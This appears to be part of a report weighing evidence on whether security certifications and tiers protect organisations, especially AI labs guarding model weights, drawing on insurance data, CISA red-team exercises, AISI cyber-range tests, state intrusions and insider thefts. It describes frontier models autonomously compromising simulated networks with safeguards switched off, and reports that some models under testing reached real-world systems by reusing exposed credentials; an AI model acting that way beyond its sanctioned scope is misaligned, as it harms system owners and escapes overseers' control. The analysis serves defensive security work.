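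A firm's size can predict network abuse and insurance claims better than indicators of its security do. The review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3 per cent more. The review also cites a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. A score that ignores size may therefore wrongly suggest that a small, careless firm is in more danger than a large, careful one.

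Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that insurers still struggle to tell clients apart precisely by their level of cyber risk. One reason is that insurers see little of what happens inside a client's network. Insurers lose money when they misjudge this risk, so they would have a strong reason to use security scores to set prices if the scores were precise. Their difficulty is therefore good evidence that current scores can sort firms roughly but can't support fine distinctions.

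### A certificate compared with none

The most striking statistic for any named tier is for Cyber Essentials, the UK government's basic scheme. Anne W wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without the certificate. The scheme certifies that an organisation has five kinds of technical control. The ordinary certificate requires a self-assessment verified by an outside body, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests.

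The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. IASME, which runs the certification scheme for the NCSC, describes the insurance in *Cyber Liability Insurance*. The policy covers up to £25,000 and is open to UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so the data come mostly from small firms. A claim means that a firm asked for help with a covered loss, which is not the same as an intrusion.

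An earlier version of the statistic, based on claims from 2022, was 80 per cent. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that this figure compared certified organisations with uncertified ones holding the same insurance policy. That is better than a comparison with all British firms. But the free policy comes with the certificate, so the uncertified firms must have obtained their cover another way and may differ from the certified ones.

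As the reported reduction rose from 80 to 92 per cent, certified firms' claim rate fell by more than half, from 20 to 8 per cent of the comparison group's rate. A real improvement that large in about two years seems unlikely, and chance may explain some of the change. In an invented example, if 25 of 1,000 uncertified firms and 2 of 1,000 certified firms made a claim, the reduction would be 92 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 66 to 98 per cent. Without the real counts, nobody can tell how precise the reported 92 per cent is.

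The government can't check it against its own records. In *Cybercrime*, a December 2025 answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) said the government knows which organisations have certificates but not whether they reported an incident. According to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, the government did not have the number of insurance payouts either.

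Certified firms are also a small and unusual group. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put their number at just over 31,000 in February 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible organisations. In Pye Tait's survey, organisations that had never held a certificate rated their concern about a successful attack at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for current and former holders. Firms that already worry about attacks are more likely to apply, though certification may also have raised their concern.

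NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) estimates that only 2 per cent of applicants fail, so comparing certified firms with others is close to comparing firms that applied with firms that didn't. The same review gives some evidence that the scheme changes behaviour, since about 40 per cent of the smallest certified organisations said they had adopted the controls for the first time. The other 60 per cent presumably had at least some of them already.

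There is less evidence for the higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus. NCSC reports that security incidents fell by about 80 per cent after St James's Place, a wealth management company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Plus. The review mentions no comparison group, so it's unclear how many incidents these businesses would have had without Plus. The result also doesn't compare Plus with the ordinary certificate, so we can't tell from it what the extra tests achieved.

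Cyber Essentials probably reduces ordinary incidents at small firms. The hospital studies by Kwon and Johnson found a similar benefit from basic requirements. But 92 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the certificate's own effect.

HITRUST, a US company that certifies how organisations protect information, publishes even more impressive figures about its own customers. Its *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62 per cent of HITRUST-certified environments reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.36 per cent in 2022. The report contrasts this with surveys in which more than 40 per cent of organisations have had a breach, a figure that HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report Infographic* (2026) attributes to a 2024 survey by the insurer Munich Re.

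The two numbers measure different things. HITRUST counts one year of reported breaches inside the certified environment, which may be only part of a company. The survey covers whole organisations, whose answers may include breaches from earlier years. At-Bay's overall claims frequency of 0.12 per cent isn't a fair comparison either. HITRUST's breach rate of 0.38 per cent is less than a hundredth of the survey's figure but about three times At-Bay's, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

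HITRUST also reports that none of the 50 largest health care breaches of 2025 on a US government list occurred in a certified environment. How much this means depends on what share of such organisations have the certificate. If 2 per cent had it and it made no difference, there would still be a 36 per cent chance of finding none among the 50.

HITRUST's headline rate combines its three levels of certification (e1, i1 and r2), so it can't show whether firms with the most demanding certificate have fewer breaches than firms with the simplest. HITRUST issues every certificate itself and therefore has the central records needed to compare them.

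### High tiers compared with lower ones

A survey by the research firm ThoughtLab compared 1,200 large organisations in 16 countries by their maturity on the NIST framework. Help Net Security's *10 best practices to reduce the probability of a material breach* reports that the organisations most advanced in applying the framework had 0.76 material breaches a year, compared with 0.81 for the rest. They also detected breaches after 119 days instead of 132.

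A gap of 0.05 breaches, about 6 per cent, is small enough to be chance. If the survey had 600 organisations in each group, the most favourable split, and breaches occurred independently, the 95 per cent range for the difference would run from about 0.15 fewer breaches a year in the advanced group to 0.05 more. The range would be wider if the split were uneven or if a few organisations had many breaches each.

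Both numbers are also self-reported, and a security chief who rates the company as advanced may be reluctant to call an incident material. Detection bias could instead hide a real benefit, because advanced organisations may notice more of their breaches. If, for example, they noticed 80 per cent and the others noticed 70 per cent, the true rates would be 0.95 for advanced organisations and 1.16 for the others, an 18 per cent reduction. The survey is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm, so it shouldn't carry much weight either way.

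The same survey found a larger gap for a different kind of maturity. Organisations most advanced in estimating the probability and cost of their risks reported 0.75 material breaches, against 0.88 for beginners. This comparison has the same weaknesses, and because the survey looked at many practices, a few were more likely to show sizeable gaps by chance.

Whether gains flatten at higher tiers remains uncertain. Kwon and Johnson found that compliance helped immature hospitals but made no difference at mature ones, which suggests that they do. Marsh's data are mixed. In 2023, a basic monitoring team had a ratio of 2.19, while one with round-the-clock staff and other advanced abilities had a ratio of only 1.56. But in the 2025 data, Risk & Insurance reports, firms with the advanced abilities did substantially better than firms with basic monitoring. Covering more computers with detection software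 also continued to help when coverage was already high.

Real gains between the highest tiers would be hard to detect in any case. Suppose each tier halves the yearly chance of an intrusion, from 16 per cent to 8, then 4, then 2. The first step prevents eight intrusions a year per 100 organisations, and the last prevents two. Detecting the first difference takes about 255 organisation-years per tier by the sample-size formula given earlier, and detecting the last takes about 1,140. A small study would probably find a benefit at the bottom and none at the top, even though each step halved the risk.

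A flat result among the top tiers is therefore not good evidence that high tiers are useless. But anyone who claims that a high tier gives much more protection still needs evidence, and none of these studies provides it.

### Which attackers the records cover

Most of these incidents were probably ordinary crimes by attackers looking for any firm that was easy to break into. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes the threat the scheme addresses as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. That matches RAND's SL1 amateurs and many of its SL2 opportunistic professionals. Even if the 92 per cent figure were exactly right, it would not apply to a group that spent months trying to get into one AI lab.

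Insurance claims from larger companies may provide some evidence about SL3, because they include ransomware attacks by capable criminal groups. But most criminals in claims data probably spend much less on each victim than the largest operations that SL3 is meant to stop. SL3 also covers insiders. An employee who copies model weights may cause no interruption, ransom demand or repair bill, so the theft might never lead to a claim.

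Basic controls may also matter against stronger attackers. Before the launch of Cyber Essentials in 2014, the NCSC's predecessor investigated attacks on several large organisations. Anne W writes that capable attackers had carried out each one using techniques that were not cutting-edge, and that at least one of five basic controls would have stopped them from progressing. This suggests that a lab without those controls gives skilled attackers an easy way in. But the controls may not keep out an attacker who can switch to more advanced methods when the simple ones fail.

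The criminals in these records may also have been less capable than those a lab faces now. The claims data in Marsh's 2023 report end in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Pain and Romanosky warn that generative AI makes even technically unskilled criminals more capable and can automate the search for weaknesses. Patching will still help against such attackers, but a seven-day target may help less if they can exploit a new flaw within hours.

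The evidence from breaches and insurance claims bears on SL1, SL2 and the part of SL3 that concerns outside criminals, but not on SL4 or SL5. A lab with a good external security score, fast patching and well-deployed controls probably has a lower risk of ordinary intrusion than a similar lab without them. A claim that a lab meets SL4 needs other evidence, because a state intelligence service that wants one lab's weights won't move on to an easier victim.

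## Weighing the evidence from simulated attacks

A red team keeps attacking a single target, whereas insurance claims and breach reports mostly describe criminals who move on when a target is difficult. The testers also know how many operations they ran and how far each one got, so they can record intrusions that the defenders never noticed. This avoids the detection bias that can make a well-monitored organisation look worse than a careless one.

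Exercises also omit much of what real attackers can do. Testers work under rules of engagement and can't extort an engineer or spend five years getting an agent hired, so a lab could repel a red team and still be open to several of RAND's nine categories of attack. Testers also have to stop on an agreed date, often after a few months, whereas the operations RAND classes as OC4 can last a year and those it classes as OC5 can last several years. Organisations usually have a say in whether their results become public, so the published exercises may not be typical.

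Labs rarely face enough simulated attacks to estimate their failure rate. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a lab that defeats ten out of ten independent attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent. It would have to defeat 29 in a row to show that the rate is below 10 per cent.

### A mature organisation that missed most of the attack

In 2022 a large US critical infrastructure organisation asked CISA to attack it. CISA (2023) described the organisation as having "a mature cyber posture". The exercise lasted three months and had two phases.

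In the first phase, the team tried to reach sensitive business systems without being noticed. It gained lasting access to the network, moved between sites in different parts of the country, and took full control of computers connected to two of the sensitive systems, but did not get into either system. A multi-factor login prompt stopped it at one. At the other, it ran out of time before it could carry out a plan that CISA considered viable. The organisation showed no sign of noticing any of this activity.

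In the second phase, the team deliberately made itself easier to notice by taking 13 actions that should each have provoked a response. The detailed results list three reactions, although CISA's summary gives the impression that the organisation missed all 13 actions. The organisation isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. The other ten actions, which included sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, drew no response.

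Three out of 13 is 23 per cent. With so few events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 54 per cent, and the real uncertainty is larger because all 13 tested the same monitoring system. Still, this is a poor result for an organisation that CISA considered mature. If the attackers had been real, a breach study would probably have recorded a mature organisation with no breach.

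The unnoticed one-gigabyte transfer is especially relevant to model weights because a thief could send a terabyte of weights in a thousand pieces of that size. At ten pieces a day, that would take 100 days. The transfer is a reason to prefer a hardware limit on outgoing data to an alarm that someone has to act on, although it does not show that a thousand transfers would go unnoticed.

The organisation's maturity did make the attack harder. CISA's team searched more than three million internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it had to trick employees by email. It obtained scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts and could not crack any of them. The multi-factor prompt also worked where the organisation had installed it.

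Most of the weaknesses were gaps in how widely the organisation applied its controls. Many users had no smart card protection, although the organisation had the technology. Most servers could send data to the internet without restriction, and one critical password had not been changed for over a decade. In Marsh's insurance data, firms that used a control more fully also had fewer breaches. A rating that gave the tested organisation credit for having smart cards would have missed the accounts that the testers used.

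"Mature" was CISA's own description, and its advisory does not tie the word to a level on any scale. The exercise is therefore evidence against relying on a general reputation for maturity, but only indirect evidence about formal tiers.

### CISA's later exercises

In early 2023, CISA ran a simulated attack on a US federal civilian agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. The team gave the agency no advance notice and imitated a long operation by a state. *CISA details security flaws exposed at civilian agency through ‘red team’ testing* (Livesay, 2024) reported that CISA gained access over an eight-month period. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, nobody noticed for five months. The agency's security was poor in several areas, and its most critical assets were exposed.

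In November 2024, CISA published an account of another exercise, again requested by a critical infrastructure organisation. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes it as a test of how well the organisation detected and responded to attacks. GBHackers' *CISA Details Red Team Assessment Including TTPs & Network Defense* gives its length as three months. The team took over a server that controls logins across the network and a dashboard that staff use to monitor and operate industrial equipment (CISA, 2024). Control of that dashboard could have physical consequences, so this team arguably got further than the one in 2022.

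The more mature organisation did better in the first two cases, as a good security scale would predict. It kept the testers out of its most sensitive systems for three months, while the weaker agency left its critical assets exposed. But the agency faced a longer attack and had no warning. A difference between two organisations could also easily be due to chance.

None of these exercises compares organisations at different tiers. That would require giving the same testers the same goal and the same amount of time at organisations with different ratings, and publishing every result, including failed attacks. CISA's exercises show that an organisation with good security in many respects can miss a long intrusion, but they can't show how much less often this happens at a higher tier.

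### Weapons and banks

The US military has tested its own systems for longer. A 2018 GAO report on weapon systems security found that Pentagon testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another system's managers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment. Programme officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

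This is strong evidence that confidence within a security programme is a poor guide to how well its system will withstand attack. It is weaker evidence about ratings, because the tests did not sort the weapons by tier. The systems were also still in development, so some may have improved before anyone used them.

Banks face similar tests. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme and its European counterpart, TIBER-EU, testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack the live systems of large financial firms. Results for individual firms are confidential, but the Bank of England publishes common weaknesses, which have included badly protected passwords, excessive access rights and poor detection. These are basic problems for some of the most closely regulated companies in the world to have. A list of common weaknesses doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, though, and outsiders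 can't match confidential results to ratings.

### AI models as attackers

Human testers are expensive, so an organisation can rarely repeat an exercise often enough to measure a rate. AI models can attack the same simulated network many times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs such experiments on what it calls cyber ranges.

AISI's first large range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI concluded that the model could attack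 small and vulnerable networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Other models soon caught up. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives later results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI then built harder networks, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy.

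| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
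| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI lab more closely than most test networks do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that AISI did not plant a way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

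The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network, at 95 per cent confidence. A single human exercise cannot provide nearly as firm an estimate. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so the result does not show how often the model would succeed against other networks with similar defences.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test conditions. Several of them helped the models:

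- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

Other conditions probably made the attack harder. The network had no cloud systems and no real users to trick, and the models had no internet access. AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

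The lack of a security team is probably the most important limitation. A good team might have noticed the attack during those 15 hours and shut it down. But the mature organisation in CISA's simulated attack had defenders, and they missed an intrusion that lasted months. An organisation should therefore not assume that its own security team would have changed the result unless it has tested that team.

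The Zero Energy results also suggest that good design is not enough. The network follows many standard defensive practices and went through an expert security review, so it would probably do well in a document audit. Yet its defenses did not stop any completed run by these two models when no one was responding to the attacks.

### Senator Warner's statement about classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a much more alarming claim about a test of Mythos. Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *The Economist* reported the remark, and Security Affairs reproduces the passage in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

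SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing at a hearing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Social media users then left out that context, and some posts said the NSA had confirmed a break-in. No government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Tom's Hardware describes the event as a controlled security evaluation, which would make it a red-team exercise and not a hostile attack.

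The reports also differ on what "almost all" refers to. IBTimes UK applies it to the classified systems the model was tested on. Security Affairs applies it to all classified systems that the NSA and Cyber Command manage, which would be a far larger claim. Nobody has published which systems were involved, whether anyone was defending them, or what access the model started with.

The claim matters because RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI systems. If Mythos broke into most systems of that kind from the outside, even the highest benchmark would be inadequate against an AI attacker. But "classified" also covers less sensitive systems, and a model that started inside a network would have had a much easier task. Warner is well placed to hear about such a test and had little reason to invent it, so some test with worrying results probably took place. Still,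 a second-hand remark that doesn't specify the type of system or where the model started is too weak to count as a test of SL5.

### How tiers age as attacks get cheaper

In 2024, before any of these models existed, RAND's experts scored the feasibility of attacks. They gave amateurs (OC1) the lowest score, 1, for finding and using zero-days.

The largest operation in OC1, RAND's lowest class of attacker, is one person with limited skill, several days and $1,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1,000 would pay for about six successful runs against Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, and running them one after another would take about four days. Breaking into Zero Energy is therefore now within OC1's limits on money and time, though an amateur would still need a foothold in the network and a model without safeguards.

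Safeguards on the best models may only delay this, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's protections. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. That estimate is quite uncertain. AISI has warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will replicate recent jumps such as Mythos's.

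Improvements in attackers' abilities affect control-list tiers and attacker-defined tiers differently. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements for CMMC Level 2 still meets them when attackers improve, but its certificate predicts less protection than it used to. SL3 requires a lab to stop ten experienced professionals with $1 million. If AI makes those ten people much more effective, a lab can drop below SL3 without changing anything, and it would need new controls to keep meeting the same definition.

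RAND's lists would have to change too. If experts now gave amateurs a score of 2 for zero-days, RAND's scoring rule would introduce measures against zero-days at SL1 instead of SL2. Some existing patching deadlines may be too long. The Essential Eight allows 48 hours for critical flaws in online services, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's latest advice as patching within hours.

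In practice, labs may lose much of the advantage of defining a security level by the attackers it must stop. A lab that claims SL3 because it has every measure in RAND's 2024 benchmark is treating the level as a list of controls, and its claim will become outdated as attackers improve. People relying on the claim need to know which year's attackers the lab had in mind.

How often a rating needs renewing depends on how fast attackers improve. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, judged by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. CMMC planned outside assessments every three years. If the trend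 continued, task length would grow about 200-fold between assessments at the faster rate and 23-fold at the slower one. Either rate makes a three-year-old rating hard to trust, although longer tasks do not translate directly into more successful thefts.

Cheaper attacks can increase the risk even if each attempt is no more likely to work. Suppose an attacker has $10,000, the budget of RAND's largest OC2 operation, and the target lab stops 98 per cent of attempts. At $429 per attempt, the attacker can afford 23 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 37 per cent. At $168, the attacker can afford 59, and the chance rises to 70 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the lab does not react. A lab that noticed the first few attempts and closed the gaps they revealed would do much better, so detection becomes more valuable as attempts get cheaper.

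### Evidence that basic controls still work

The attacks that organisations report look much less advanced than those in AISI's tests. In late November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organisations that neglected basic security.

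This is good evidence that basic tiers still help against ordinary attackers, but weaker evidence about labs, because the NCSC can judge only the attacks that someone noticed, and those are probably the clumsier ones. The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. Open models trail the best closed ones, so some of these attackers probably had weaker tools than a well-funded group would. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

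Even strong models often use simple methods. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while developers were testing their models' security skills, some models reached systems in the real world. The models came from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better control of credentials would presumably have stopped some of these intrusions.

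The best models also have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent of each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human judgements of difficulty don't reliably predict what an AI attacker will find difficult. RAND's scores could be unreliable for the same reason.

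Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and reports that it found and fixed several real problems. Software makers are also fixing far more flaws than before. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. These fixes remove opportunities for attackers only at organisations that install them.

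Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is uncertain. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender who lets an AI agent change a live network risks breaking it, while an attacker can usually try again after a failure. An AI lab is better placed than most organisations because it has early access to its own best model and can use it to search its systems for flaws before anyone else has a comparable tool. This early access helps little if the lab takes months to fix the flaws it finds.

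## Weighing state intrusions and insider thefts

Real thefts are the closest thing to a test of SL3, SL4 and SL5 against the attackers those levels are meant to stop. Red teams have to stop on an agreed date and can't blackmail anyone, but intelligence services and dishonest employees don't have those limits. A theft from an organization at a given tier can prove that the tier doesn't guarantee protection. Known thefts can't show how often the tier fails, though, because nobody publishes the number of attempts it stopped.

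### Government email on Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to China read the email of senior US officials on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts. Its victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

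When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the server accepts any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could forge tokens. A software flaw made the server accept consumer signatures for business and government accounts too, so the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

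Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, though it had drawn up 46 hypotheses.

Unlike a lab that has lost its weights, Microsoft could cancel the stolen key, and it did so on 24 June 2023.

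The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the new activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and only Microsoft could identify most of them. This is an example of detection bias, because the victim with the best monitoring was the first that could report a breach.

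Federal agencies are supposed to use cloud services that FedRAMP has authorised, and Microsoft's government email service was authorised. The theft is therefore evidence that FedRAMP authorisation did not stop a state operation. It is not a clear test of FedRAMP High, which RAND's SL4 benchmark requires, because the board's review does not give the service's authorisation level.

The board's criticisms probably apply to FedRAMP High as well. It found that existing government compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", the practices that failed. FedRAMP takes many of its controls from NIST SP 800-53, and the board recommended changing that catalogue to cover cloud identity systems better. High is a stricter selection from the same catalogue, so it is likely to have the same gap. The board also wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old authorisations,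 hold special reviews of the most important services and require better logs.

FedRAMP had authorised services from Google, Amazon and Oracle as well as Microsoft, but the board found that other major cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, redesigned its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009, and now records many tokens when it issues them so it can recognise a forgery. Companies with the same kind of authorisation could therefore differ greatly on the control that mattered most in this intrusion.

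The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It cited the company's failure to detect the theft on its own and its delay in correcting a public explanation of how the group got the key. Microsoft published that explanation in September 2023, realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for it, and didn't correct it until March 2024. An auditor with a list of controls would struggle to score a company's willingness to put security ahead of new features, but could check some of the board's evidence, such as the fact that a seven-year-old key still worked.

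### A certified product from a breached company

F5, a US company whose equipment manages and protects network traffic for many large organisations, disclosed a similar theft in October 2025. It said a state-backed group had long-term access to its systems and had downloaded files from the development environment for its main product, BIG-IP. The files included some of BIG-IP's source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 learned of the intrusion in August 2025, and press reports said the group had had access for at least a year. The company said it had found no evidence that the group had altered its software.

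BIG-IP has held certificates under the Common Criteria and under FIPS 140, a US government standard for encryption. Those certificates mainly concern what the product does, but the thieves targeted the network where F5 builds it. An AI lab could make the same mistake by relying on a certificate for its encryption hardware while researchers keep copies of the weights outside that hardware. Since nobody has published a company-wide security level for F5, the theft is better evidence about what certificates cover than about how well high tiers protect.

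### Thefts from Top Secret environments

Insiders have repeatedly taken material from US organisations that had to provide Top Secret/SCI protection, the standard that RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for.

| Insider | Material taken | How the theft became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edward Snowden, contractor at the NSA | Up to 1.5 million documents, by a congressional committee's estimate | Newspapers published some of them in June 2013 |
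| Joshua Schulte, CIA software engineer | The "Vault 7" hacking tools; between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in total | WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017, about a year after the theft |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard computer technician | Hundreds of documents | Copies posted in online chat groups spread in April 2023 |

The public learned of each theft because the material appeared in the open. A thief working for an intelligence service would try to keep it secret. The CIA's task force on the Vault 7 loss wrote in 2017 that the agency might still be unaware of the theft if a state had received the data and not released it.

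The upper estimate for Vault 7 also weakens RAND's assumption that terabytes of data are hard to copy unnoticed, because size protects data only if someone measures how much leaves. The CIA could not tell whether it had lost 180 gigabytes or nearly 200 times as much.

All three organisations had strict rules, but official reviews found serious gaps in how they applied them. The CIA task force called day-to-day security "woefully lax" in the unit that built the hacking tools. It reported that the unit had let users share administrator passwords, had no effective controls on removable drives, and kept old data available indefinitely. The system that held the tools did not monitor what users did.

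The NSA had trouble closing its security gaps even after the Snowden leaks. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency's reforms had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, or the number authorised to move data between systems. The agency had also not fully installed technology to oversee privileged users. The NSA had money, expertise and an urgent reason to act, so an AI lab should expect similar reforms to be difficult.

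Teixeira's colleagues noticed a problem well before the leak became public. The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that supervisors knew of several occasions when Teixeira had looked at intelligence unrelated to his job, and that some deliberately withheld part of what they knew from security officials. The inspector general judged that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. An assessor checking documents would have found a reporting rule without learning that staff were ignoring it.

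These thefts do not directly test RAND's SL5 benchmark, which adds many other measures. Some of the failures broke standards the organisations were supposed to meet, so they were partly due to poor implementation. But these cases show that an organisation with guarded buildings, vetted staff and separate networks can still lose its secrets to a lone insider. RAND places such an insider in OC3, two classes below the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

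### Linwei Ding at Google

The documented case closest to theft at an AI lab involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Ding helped build the software that runs Google's AI data centres. He took confidential files containing designs for Google's chips and computing systems, but not model weights.

Google had many of the controls an assessor would look for. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor login and a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Only staff whose jobs required it could see the most sensitive material. Software and analysts compared badge records with login locations to find suspicious activity. Prosecutors had a reason to make these controls sound impressive, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

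According to the indictment, Ding got around the controls by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs, and uploading them to a personal Google account between May 2022 and May 2023. The indictment cited more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice later raised the figure to more than 1,000.

During that year Ding spent about five months in China, where he helped a start-up raise money as its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company. Google did not know about either role. At one point while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google building so that he would seem to be at work in the United States.

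Google detected another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google accepted his assurance without first checking the records it already had of his network activity. About three weeks later, it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched those records and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began.

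A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

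Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

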